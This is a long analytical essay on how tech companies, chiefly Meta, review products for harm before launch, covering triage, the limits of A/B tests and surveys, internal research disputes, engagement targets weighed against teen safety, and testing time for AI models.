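A system that sorted at random would have a miss rate of about 90%. If the company keeps its reviewers, automation beats the old total of 40 as long as the miss rate stays below a third. If it cuts review hours, automation never does better than before. Meta says its experts now concentrate on novel and high-impact cases, but it also cut jobs, so it probably used at least some of the time saved to lower costs. The table may understate the benefits of automation, because an automated decision at Meta comes with requirements that could make some harmful changes safe.

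Overall accuracy would hide most of this. At a 20% miss rate, 17,980 of the 18,000 cleared changes are harmless, so the company could accurately report that its clearances were right 99.9% of the time. Random audits can also mislead, because auditors who checked 500 of the cleared changes would have a 57% chance of finding none of the 20 harmful ones. They would learn more by adding disguised versions of known harmful features to the queue and counting how many the system clears.

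### How triage goes wrong

A product team can understate its own risks without lying. A team that builds messaging for everybody can honestly say that a feature isn't "aimed at minors", even if millions of teenagers will use it. An independent reviewer can check for this by filling in the same form for a sample of changes and comparing the resulting risk tiers with the teams' own. If the teams' ratings are nearly always lower, they are probably slanting their answers. They are also likely to be doing so if low ratings become much more common soon after teams learn which answers trigger a full review.

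Large changes can also avoid full review when they ship in pieces, sometimes only because engineers like to work in small steps. For example, one update might let an inbox accept messages from strangers but leave the option off, another might add a setting, and a one-line change might later turn the option on for teenagers. Each change looks minor, and nobody reviews their combined effect. Several low-risk approvals for the same product within a few weeks are a reason to look more closely. AI agents make this harder because, as Microsoft notes, their risks increasingly depend on how models, tools and permissions combine. Reviewers therefore need to examine the resulting product as well as the latest update.

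Old approvals cause problems when teams apply them to new uses. If reviewers once approved message requests from strangers for adults, a team might cite that decision when it extends the feature to teenagers, because the code is the same. This is a risk in any system of precedents, including Google's. Reviewers can reduce it by recording the conditions behind each approval and testing again when those conditions change. Microsoft reused the safeguards from its image generator MAI-Image-1 in the next version, but also checked more than 2,000 of the new model's images by hand before rating the risk as low. Auditors should worry when several launches rely on one old approval and nobody has repeated the tests.

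Box-ticking is harder to spot because the paperwork looks complete. Pre-filled forms could make it worse. They save experts hours of gathering information, but a product manager who accepts an AI-written description hasn't had to think about how a groomer would use the feature. Auditors can look for identical wording in unrelated projects, forms completed in a few minutes, and pre-filled answers that hardly anyone corrects. They can also ask product teams for an example of a design they changed because of a question on the form.

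## Gathering evidence of harm before launch

When triage sends a change to full review, the reviewers must find out whether it would hurt anyone. For the option that lets strangers message teenagers, they could run an A/B test, ask teenagers about their experiences, try to misuse the option themselves, or consult people who work with victims. The A/B test is usually the fastest, but it misses many of the worst harms.

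### What a short A/B test can detect

Suppose a company gives the option to one million teenagers for two weeks and compares them with a million who don't have it. The teenagers open the app five times a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary) of five. If the option annoyed people and cut that average by 1%, the drop would be about seven times the size of a typical chance difference between groups this large, and analysts would notice it on the first day.

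Now suppose that groomers seriously harm one teenager in 100,000 each month, and that the option doubles this rate. In two weeks the company should expect about five victims in the comparison group and ten in the group with the option. A gap that small often arises by chance. If only one victim in ten tells the company, it will probably get one report or none from each group. A longer test would help, but the product team would have to wait for it. The extra time matters especially because a groomer may spend weeks winning a child's trust.

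Harm can also build up across many small changes. If a test can only detect a 3% rise in unwanted messages, ten changes that each cause a 1% rise will all pass, although together they cause a rise of about 10%. Jason Sattizahn, who spent more than six years at Meta and studied safety in virtual reality, describes a similar pattern in his written answers to the US Senate, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. He says Meta generally split product decisions into very small pieces, measured each over a short period and used the results to raise engagement step by step. He is a critic giving a general impression, but the statistical problem does not depend on Meta's motives.

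An A/B test of a feature also can't measure how the whole platform affects people, because both groups keep using it. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) makes a related criticism of an experiment Meta ran with academics. For three months, the experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, from a platform that Meta had already cleaned up. If such a small change has little effect, that is weak evidence about a platform with no clean-up at all.

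### Asking users

Interviews are useful for showing how a harm happens. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts and others suing Meta and other platforms, quotes from a Meta study of 24 people who struggled to control their Facebook use. One said, "I spend a lot of time on the videos because they start automatically." That gives a reviewer a specific feature to test. But Meta chose these people because they had a problem, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

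Surveys can estimate how common a harm is, though the answer depends heavily on the questions. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and concluded that 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had a mild form. In 2019 it revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got a figure of 12.5%. The changes in questions and countries may explain some or all of this fourfold increase. Plaintiffs suing Meta complain that it published 3.1% as an upper bound and never published the higher figure.

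Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, worked on a survey of Instagram users when he returned to the company as a consultant. In 2021 it asked them whether they had had various bad experiences in the past seven days. Béjar told the Senate in 2023 that 13% of users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances in that week. About 26% had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts. *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of court filings by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, reports that in a 2021 company survey more than 8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had seen someone on Instagram harm themselves, or threaten to, in the past week.

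Meta's public reports used a much smaller-looking number called prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. For bullying on Instagram in late 2021, it was about 0.05%. Both measures can be right. The University of Technology Sydney's article implies that an Instagram user views roughly 1,050 posts a day. At that rate, a prevalence of 0.05% would mean that the average user sees a bullying post about once every two days.

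The measures also count different things. A stranger who tells a 14-year-old that she looks mature may break no rule, in which case prevalence excludes the message even if it frightens her. Béjar's survey would count it if she saw it as a sexual advance. But surveys are imperfect too, because people misremember and disagree about what counts as bullying. Meta responded that prevalence and user surveys measure different things and that it uses both. That is true, but prevalence mainly shows how well a company enforces its rules, and reviewers of a new feature need to know what will happen to the people who use it.

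Béjar's questions could also make A/B tests much better at finding harm. Unwanted advances are common enough that a company that surveyed 10,000 teenagers in each group would almost certainly detect a rise from 13% to 15% in the share reporting them. The survey would still miss rarer crimes, but a rise in unwanted advances would be an early warning of them.

### Trying out the abuse and asking experts

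For harms too rare to count, reviewers can write abuse scenarios, like GitHub's story of Bob and Alice, and follow each one through the product. In adversarial testing, testers attempt the abuse themselves. For the messaging option, they might set up adult test accounts and see how many fake teenage accounts they can contact before the system stops them. If they succeed, the company learns of the weakness before any child is hurt. It learns less if they fail, because real groomers have more time and may be more inventive. Neither method shows how often the abuse would happen.

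Child-protection workers and former investigators can make the scenarios more realistic. Their view is partial too, since they mostly meet people who have already been harmed. According to the Lieff Cabraser brief, Meta surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022, and 81% said that social media made patients' anxiety disorders worse. Clinicians see few of the teenagers who are fine, so the figure is weak evidence about the average user. It is better evidence of how an already anxious teenager might react to a new feature.

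Companies can also ignore the experts they consult. Sattizahn told the Senate that Meta ignored experts when their advice threatened to slow launches or growth. An outside expert's advice is easier to assess later if the company records what the expert saw and recommended, and what the product team changed.

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed a study, called Project Mercury, to measure the effect of its apps as a whole. With help from the survey company Nielsen, it planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. The researchers would combine surveys with Meta's usage logs and data from participants' smartphones to study wellbeing, news consumption, political polarisation and daily social life. They thought the design was much better than that of outside studies.

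The team ran pilot tests before the full study. People who gave up Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison", according to an internal presentation from September 2020. Meta then stopped the project. The plaintiffs allege that Meta stopped it because it disliked the result, and that it hid the findings.

The Lieff Cabraser brief quotes internal Meta documents that attribute the study's result to negative media coverage of the company, which had supposedly influenced participants' answers. Nick Clegg, who later asked for more wellbeing staff, questioned whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison. A third worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful.

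Newsio's *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study showed only that people who already thought Facebook harmed them felt better after a break from it. In a fuller explanation in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), Stone said the researchers knew that expectations could distort the results and had designed the study to overcome this. He said the pilot tested whether the design worked, and the study ended because it didn't.

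Stone describes a real difficulty. People know when they are taking a break from Facebook, so the study could not use a placebo as a drug trial can. But the result he summarizes has two possible explanations. People who thought Facebook was bad for them may have felt better because they expected to, or because it really was bad for them. Meta could have tried to separate these explanations by recording everyone's expectations beforehand, asking a third group to give up a different app, and relying more on smartphone data, such as late-night use. Stopping after a failed pilot is defensible, but the result worried some of Meta's own staff, and the brief describes no attempt to redesign the study.

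If Meta had completed a sound version of Mercury, it would have learned roughly how much a month away from both apps changes people's wellbeing, and perhaps which users it helps most. The phone data could have shown what people did instead. *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a one-week study in which participants cut their social media use sharply, but their total screen time hardly changed. Some very depressed participants felt better, while others noticed no difference. Mercury could not have shown which feature caused an effect, or how years of use affect someone who started at 12.

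An academic experiment run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 US election suggests how large the effect is likely to be. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* compares people who left one of the platforms for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. On a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety, leaving for the full period improved scores by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. That is roughly as if 4% of people had moved from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, though this finding was exploratory.

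Northeastern Global News notes that the experiment relied on self-reports, lost more people from one group than the other, and took place during an election campaign. Still, if Mercury had produced a similar result, Meta could have published a small average effect along with the study's limitations. That might well have hurt the company less than the tobacco comparison did.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked the company whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety, and it answered "No." The Mercury pilot doesn't directly contradict that answer, because the brief doesn't describe it as measuring teenage girls separately. The answer is harder to reconcile with a 2019 Meta presentation in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, although their own accounts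 of the cause are different from a measured correlation.

### Research on children in virtual reality

Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, another former Meta researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children who use its virtual-reality headsets. They were among six current and former employees who submitted sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

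Cayce Savage was the only researcher on Meta's virtual-reality team who specialised in young users. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she says lawyers edited survey questions, removed information from reports, and rejected some topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including what harms children were experiencing. When Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10, she needed special permission to study children aged 10 to 12 and never got it. She says that before the decision Meta had studied whether the headset was suitable for children of that age, but not whether the content was. She couldn't collect her own evidence of harm, so she turned to public app reviews.

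Sattizahn gives a similar account. He says lawyers told him that some studies could not go ahead because having the data would be risky for Meta, and that they also barred certain analyses that might make the products look harmful. Both researchers describe an interview in Germany in which a family talked about the experiences of a child under 13. Meta later had the data deleted.

Meta denies the central claim. It says lawyers advise on research but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies go ahead. It also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022 and has never had a blanket ban on research with under-13s. It neither confirmed nor disputed the researchers' account of the German interview, but said privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.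 Savage and Sattizahn reply that the mother consented, that nobody interviewed the child and that they recorded nothing that would identify him.

The two researchers agree that Meta did a lot of safety research, some of which they did themselves, so the figure of 180 studies doesn't rebut their claims. Savage adds that some approved studies didn't happen, including her own project on checking users' ages. The dispute over editing should be easier to settle, because earlier drafts would show what changed and whose comments led to it. Savage's account of the lower age limit matters most for pre-launch review. If she is right, reviewers had to judge a product for ten-year-olds without any research on how ten-year-olds would use it.

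### The incentive not to know

Research that finds a harm can help a company fix it, but it also creates a document that an employee can leak or a court can order the company to hand over. After Frances Haugen leaked internal research in 2021, Meta changed how it handled sensitive studies. An internal FAQ, which Savage quotes, told staff to balance the company's "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". Meta says the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful to product teams. Savage says lawyers told her the changes were meant to reduce the risk to Meta. One employee objected to a catchy acronym for a study of teenagers because it would "sound more interesting when/if it leaks".

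Researching a product's harms carries a legal risk, because plaintiffs can use the findings as evidence against the company. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to decide the states' case in Meta's favour without a trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) repeatedly cites Meta's research, including a 2019 presentation on teenagers which found that "addiction is common on IG".

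Meta continued to do some research. In 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year and surveyed 60,000 adults and teenagers in 12 countries. The plaintiffs say it published neither study. Responding to the lawsuits in general in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta says it researches difficult questions and acts on the answers. It seems more likely that Meta became more careful about what it studied and who saw the results than that it chose complete ignorance.

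A company can also reduce its risk by how it designs a study. O'Connor (2026) argues in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* that court documents show Meta explicitly planned to do this. For example, a one-week study of adults is less likely to find harm than a year-long study of 14-year-olds, even if the researchers report both honestly.

One remedy is to require companies by law to study a product's potential harms before launch. The UK's mandatory risk assessments partly do this, and a stronger rule could require research on children before a company opens a product to them. One objection is that a reluctant company will choose a study that is unlikely to find harm. A regulator could specify the age group, the outcomes to measure and the length of the study, but it would have to do so for thousands of products, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. The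 requirement therefore makes most sense for a few large decisions, such as lowering a minimum age.

Others propose requiring companies to publish their findings. This would have made the Mercury pilot public, along with Meta's criticisms of it. But a company that must publish every embarrassing result has even more reason not to start a study. Some findings, such as a list of the ways testers got past a filter, would also help abusers.

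Publication works better when the company commits to it before anyone knows the result. For its 2020 election research with academics, Meta gave up the right to restrict their findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). The project's independent evaluator still called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta could decline to do it again. A 23-country experiment on reducing social media use, which is collecting data during 2026, depends less on a company's goodwill. The journal *Nature* reviewed the plan in advance and will judge the finished paper on whether the researchers followed it, whatever they find, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*. Outsiders can run such a study only on products already in use,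 not on features that only the company has seen.

The third proposal is to protect candid research from use in lawsuits. A 2005 American law does something similar for hospitals, keeping much of their analysis of medical errors out of court so that staff will report mistakes. A broad protection of this kind would have denied the states and school districts suing Meta much of the evidence they built their cases on. A company could also hide damaging material by routing it through protected research. A narrower version might protect only studies that the company sends promptly to a regulator, and only if the company acts on serious findings. That seems the most promising of the three proposals, though a company would still have to trust the regulator to keep the studies confidential.

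### Testing time for AI models

AI developers need evidence about what a model can do as well as how people will use it. In a capability test, testers give the model tasks that resemble parts of a dangerous project, such as finding a way into a computer network or solving a laboratory problem. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may need instructions or tools that the testers haven't found. Some developers also run trials in which novices attempt a task with or without the model's help.

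A shorter testing period weakens the evidence for safety even when every test comes out well. Ten testers working for one week can run as many tasks as one tester working for ten weeks, but they have less time to learn from early results and design better attacks. A week is also too short for most trials with novices and for properly repeating the tests after the developer adds a safeguard.

The best-known dispute over rushed testing concerns OpenAI's GPT-4o. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, relying partly on unnamed employees, that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. It also held back the model's new voice features for further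 work. GPT-4 had received six months of safety work, but GPT-4o was closer to existing models and may have needed less.

It is less clear how long developers tested the models they released in 2026. A count of days would be hard to interpret anyway, because a developer may test early versions for months and the released version for only a few days. Developers could make testing times comparable by publishing the date testers received the final version and any planned tests they dropped for lack of time.

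## Weighing harm against engagement and revenue

Once reviewers have evidence that a product could hurt people, the company has to decide how much engagement or revenue to give up to prevent the harm. Executives make the biggest of these decisions themselves and shape thousands of smaller ones in advance through the targets they set, the work they reward and the metrics they protect.

### Targets, reviews and bonuses

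Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so its revenue depends on engagement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cites testimony to this effect from Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, and an email in which the finance chief asked for updates on goals for teenage users.

Executives pass this pressure down to staff as targets. School districts suing Meta quote several in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the brief that also describes Project Mercury. One goal for the first half of 2014 was to increase time spent by 5%. Under questioning, Mark Zuckerberg confirmed that a 2016 document set a goal of 12%. A later plan was to raise the time each daily user spent on Instagram from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026.

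Targets matter more when pay depends on them. In August 2026, Arturo Béjar told the jury in the states' case that performance reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, according to Ortutay's *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026). "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. Joshua Simons, a research scientist at Facebook from 2018 to 2022, similarly told the school districts' lawyers that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement.

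Béjar was an employee only until 2015 and returned as a contractor in 2019, so he knew the later review system less directly. Simons's evidence helps fill that gap. Meta told the jury that it believes it has a responsibility to act on teenagers' mental health. News outlets also provided some evidence on the other side, reporting in early 2019 that Facebook had added progress on "major social issues" to the goals that determined its company-wide bonus. But such a bonus gives each employee little reason to change a particular product, because one product hardly affects the total.

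Engagement targets can affect safety even when nobody is callous. Suppose the manager of a messaging feature for teenagers must increase sessions by 3% this half-year, and a warning screen would cut messages by a tenth. If she adds the screen, her boss will notice the drop in usage but not the harm the screen prevents.

### Guardrails and the burden of proof

Meta had some guardrail metrics to protect users and others to protect the business. According to the school districts' brief, under a technical document, changes to the ranking algorithm, which decides what people see, were allowed to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.1% for users in general but by up to 0.24% for teenagers. An expert whom Meta had hired and later withdrew conceded that this could plausibly mean weaker protection for teenagers. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since teenagers are a smaller group and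 their results vary more by chance. If so, the answer is to test on more teenagers or for longer, because a looser limit leaves the least experienced users with less protection.

The business guardrails were sometimes stricter. When Instagram developed its "Take a Break" reminder in 2021, it planned to disregard any version that materially reduced growth, engagement or revenue. The team could not test the reminder as a default for new teenage users because managers regarded it as a "one-way door", meaning that turning it off later would look terrible. This fear of bad publicity is reasonable, but it can stop a company from trying a safety feature at all. Without a test, staff also couldn't learn whether core metrics would fall as much as they feared.

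According to SBS, George Volichenko, the former Instagram data scientist who testified about the reminder, also said that leaders did not approve turning on Quiet Mode, which limits notifications, by default for younger teenagers. He said default safety features would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that the company had stalled on the break reminder. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Low take-up is weak evidence for this, because few people change any setting. Mosseri estimated in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who turned the reminder on in early tests kept it on, but those teenagers had chosen it, so their behaviour doesn't show what the rest wanted either. Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram made the reminder a default in its 2024 teen accounts.

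The burden of proof matters as much as the limits. Engagement is easy to measure precisely. In one Instagram experiment, analysts estimated that time spent fell by just 0.29%. But a short test can miss even a doubling of serious harm. A rule against launching anything that measurably makes things worse is therefore not neutral. It can block a safety feature that barely reduces engagement while letting through a new product that does a lot of harm.

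Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and wellbeing from 2020 to 2023, testified that it was "generally pretty difficult" to make safety changes that would significantly affect growth or daily users. Such difficulty would be expected if the safety team had to prove both that a change helped and that it barely reduced growth or daily users.

### Private accounts for teenagers

The fullest record of such a decision concerns private accounts on Instagram. Only approved followers can see a private account's posts, but in 2019 strangers could still message, tag and mention it. That autumn a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, who were particularly upset by unwanted sexual messages. Almost all of them thought younger users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended this, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers.

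The company did not finish making the change until 2024. These dates come from the school districts' brief and Meta's public announcements.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | Meta asks its growth team to estimate the cost of private accounts for teenagers, then puts off the issue |
| April 2020 | Leaders decide against new default settings |
| August 2020 | Five teams recommend a launch, the growth team opposes it, and Meta does not launch |
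| March 2021 | Meta announces that adults can no longer message teenagers who don't follow them |
| July 2021 | Meta announces private accounts by default for new users under 16, or under 18 in some countries |
| September 2024 | Meta announces Teen Accounts, which also make existing teenagers' accounts private |

The growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, had estimated by April 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year under a true private default. In August it predicted that the number of teenagers using the app each day would be 2.2% lower after five years. Meta also had an estimate that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages.

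These figures aren't enough to decide the matter, because one counts messages and the other counts users. Preventing 5.4 million interactions a day amounts to about two billion a year, or roughly 1,300 for every monthly teenage user lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an unwanted interaction is and how much a teenage user is worth, and to whom.

One way to compare the harm with the lost engagement is to put both in dollars. According to an internal document quoted in the brief, someone who joined Facebook at 13 had a lifetime value to Meta of about $350, more than someone who joined at any other teenage age. If each lost Instagram user were worth that much, the change would cost about $525 million a year, or 27 cents for each unwanted interaction prevented. By refusing to make the change, Meta would in effect have valued preventing each one at less than 27 cents. The true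 cost was probably lower, since many lost users would have been older, lived in countries where advertising earns less, or come back later.

Twenty-seven cents seems a lot to spend to stop one spam message but very little to stop an adult from soliciting a child, and the 5.4 million figure evidently doesn't separate the two. The plaintiffs multiply it by 365 and describe the result as interactions between adults and minors. But the estimate they first quote covers unwanted interactions in general, and one of their examples is a spam account that messaged an 11-year-old.

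Nothing in the brief suggests that anyone at Meta wrote down how much growth a reduction in harm was worth, but leaders made that judgment when they decided whose estimate should prevail. In August 2020, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and wellbeing teams all recommended launching immediately. Only the growth team disagreed, and leaders sided with it. According to a later internal document, "the growth impact was too high".

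There were reasons to doubt the benefits. One employee wrote that private accounts had a terrible effect on teenage engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". Two researchers argued in April 2020 that tighter defaults would stop new users from making good connections with people they didn't know. But the plaintiffs say that those researchers had wanted the change and that leaders asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The doubts might have justified a smaller trial or a different design, but they don't explain why the growth estimate outweighed the advice of five teams. The long delay seems to reflect commercial incentives, even if nobody knew exactly how much harm it allowed.

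The 2021 version was a compromise in which new users under 16 chose between a public and a private account, with private already selected. *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram*, a *Washington Post* investigation carried by the Anchorage Daily News, reports that eight in ten young people accepted the private setting in Meta's tests, so the compromise probably protected most of the new users it reached. Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) quotes an outside safety expert who praised the change for making young people's posts less visible to adults. But the change did not cover existing users, whom Meta only encouraged to switch, or teenagers who had lied about their age. One older internal document estimated that at least 30% of teenagers had registered as adults.

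Meta now cites private accounts as a decision it made because it was right, even though it could hurt engagement and growth. It says teenagers with the new protections had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. Mosseri gave a more commercial reason when the company announced the 2024 change, which would affect over 100 million accounts. He called it a business decision and said that earning parents' trust would be in Instagram's long-term interest (Axios, *Instagram overhauls teen accounts with sweeping privacy, age-verification changes*, 2024). The two explanations are compatible, and by 2024 lawsuits from dozens of states had also made it more expensive for Meta to leave teenagers' accounts public.

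### Two changes to Facebook's feed

A fair way to judge such cases is to ask whether the company would have decided differently if the safer option had not reduced engagement or revenue. If it probably would have, commercial incentives influenced the decision. If the safety benefit was doubtful or the change would have hurt users in other ways, the decision may have been an ordinary judgement.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), such as conversations between friends. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, the company gave a like one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30. The company said the change would improve people's wellbeing. Staff had also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

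But people often comment on things that make them angry. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more negative messages. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing, and Facebook did this for political and health posts in 2020. Notes from an April 2020 meeting show that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI. Facebook responded that people will exploit any ranking system and that its integrity team worked to limit the problem.

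Incentives only partly explain this case. Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions (MSI) partly as a measure of what was good for users, so a manager who trusted the metric could sincerely resist a change that lowered it. But Facebook used MSI as a guardrail against a safety change even though, by 2020, its own research had given Zuckerberg reasons to distrust the metric.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. *The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that many people saw were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a system to predict which posts users would rate bad and to show them less prominently. The system worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds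 but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it.

According to the *Times*, an internal summary described the first results as good apart from the fall in visits, and gave that fall as the reason for trying something else. If visits had held steady, Facebook would probably have kept the stronger version. There are other possible defences of the decision. Users disagree about which posts are bad for the world, and a system that predicts their opinions will sometimes hide serious news. People who visit less may also be enjoying the feed less.

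### Hidden like counts

With Project Daisy, Meta tried to make Instagram less of a popularity contest by hiding the like counts on other people's posts. Users could still see the counts on their own. In tests, people who couldn't see others' counts compared likes less often, and Meta's researchers concluded that the change would make users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves.

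The tests also showed a 1% fall in Instagram's advertising revenue. The margin of error in the leaked results was 0.9 percentage points, so the real loss could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.9%. *Bloomberg* had reported that Instagram took in about $20 billion in 2019, 1% of which would be about $200 million a year. Meta did not launch the feature in 2020 as planned. Zuckerberg wrote that he liked the idea of not quantifying likes but was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive.

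When Instagram released the option to hide like counts in May 2021, users had to turn it on themselves. Only 0.72% did, according to an internal document quoted in the school districts' brief. Instagram said hidden counts had helped some people and annoyed others, who used the counts to see what was popular, so it was giving everyone a choice.

Meta's decision on Daisy, which hid like counts, is the closest of these cases to an ordinary judgement. Its researchers only tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, calling it "a judgment call", and advised against launching it on Facebook, where likes were not a top concern for most users. Some Instagram users did lose something useful when the counts were hidden. But instead of leaving users to choose to hide the counts, Instagram could have hidden them by default and let users turn them back on. Members of Meta's safety teams later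 complained that the bar for wellbeing improvements was too high for anyone to reach. One wrote that if they couldn't launch Daisy, with all the research behind it, they doubted they could launch any broad change for wellbeing.

According to The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026), Meta's leaders made a similar choice about cosmetic filters the same year, preferring an option described in emails as posing a risk to wellbeing but having less impact on growth.

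### A limit on lost advertising revenue

The most explicit trade-off involves fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about scam advertising at Meta. The US Virgin Islands then sued the company, and the *Complaint* from its Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs repeats many of the details. The team that vetted suspicious advertisers allegedly could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta took in $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so the limit for that period would have been about $135 million.

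Meta allegedly earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk. If so, the team could have removed ads worth less than 4% of that revenue before reaching its limit. Meta had also projected that scams and other banned products would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the 10% estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

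Companies have good reason to be careful about banning advertisers, since an honest shop that loses its account by mistake can lose most of its customers. But if mistaken bans were Meta's main concern, it would have limited the share of honest advertisers that its team could block. A limit on lost revenue applies even if every blocked advertiser is a criminal. So if Reuters' account of the limit is right, this is the clearest case of commercial incentives restricting safety work. If Stone is right, the figure was a routine forecast of what enforcement would cost. A record of whether the team ever exceeded 0.15%, and what happened next, would help settle which account is right.

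The Virgin Islands also alleges that Meta places the same kind of "guardrails" on staff who work on youth safety. The scam documents don't establish this broader claim.

### Changes made at a cost

Companies sometimes give up engagement. In January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos and making similar changes had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%, which was roughly two minutes a day for each daily user. He said the business would be stronger for it in the long term. Revenue still grew 47% that quarter from a year earlier, so the company could afford the experiment, and the episode shows that a drop in time spent doesn't always reduce revenue right away.

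Mosseri made a more general version of this argument to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, saying he could hardly imagine a case in which putting safety first was not good for revenue (Newsday, 2026). He also said that Instagram earns less from teenagers than from any other age group, because they tend not to click on ads and many have little money to spend. The opposing lawyer answered that people who join young stay longer, so they can be worth a lot over their lifetimes. Meta's $350 estimate supports the lawyer's point.

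Project Daisy seems to contradict Mosseri only in the short run, because a product that makes people miserable may lose them later. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation cited by the US District Court, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. This is only a correlation, since some of them may have been planning to quit anyway, but it suggests that excessive use can eventually cause Meta to lose users.

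Better evidence comes from a notification experiment that Meta's data scientists described in 2022. They sent some Facebook users far fewer notifications. These users used the app less at first, but over the following year their use recovered and then rose above that of people who got the usual number. A two-week A/B test would have led the company to reject a change that helped both users and the business.

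The long-run argument is often right, but most managers must meet their targets within six months and may have moved to another team by the time users come back. The argument fails where the victims don't leave. Someone who loses their savings to a scam ad may keep using Facebook to talk to their family. A company that believes the argument could show it by running more year-long tests of safety features and giving their results priority over those of shorter tests.

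### Competition between AI developers

At AI developers, the pressure is often about when to launch. Suppose two companies each have a model almost ready, and each would prefer that both spend another month testing. If either thinks the other will launch now, it may launch too, because the first to launch could win customers who never switch back. Both then test less than they wanted to. Unlike Meta's managers, their executives can't solve the problem just by valuing safety more, because each company still loses customers if the other launches first.

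Internal documents from early 2023, just after ChatGPT's success, show executives weighing risk against speed. *The New York Times* reported that a Google presentation proposed a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and said the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. At Microsoft, Sam Schillace, a senior technology executive, told colleagues that it would be a fatal mistake to worry about problems they could fix later, because the first company to introduce a new kind of product often wins in the long term.

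Both documents show what senior people wanted, but not which tests anyone skipped. Launching early is not always reckless, because developers learn about some faults only when the public uses a model, and an early release to a small group can expose those faults while the stakes are low. Schillace's rule works for a chatbot that gives clumsy answers, but it works badly for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the developer can't undo that help with an update.

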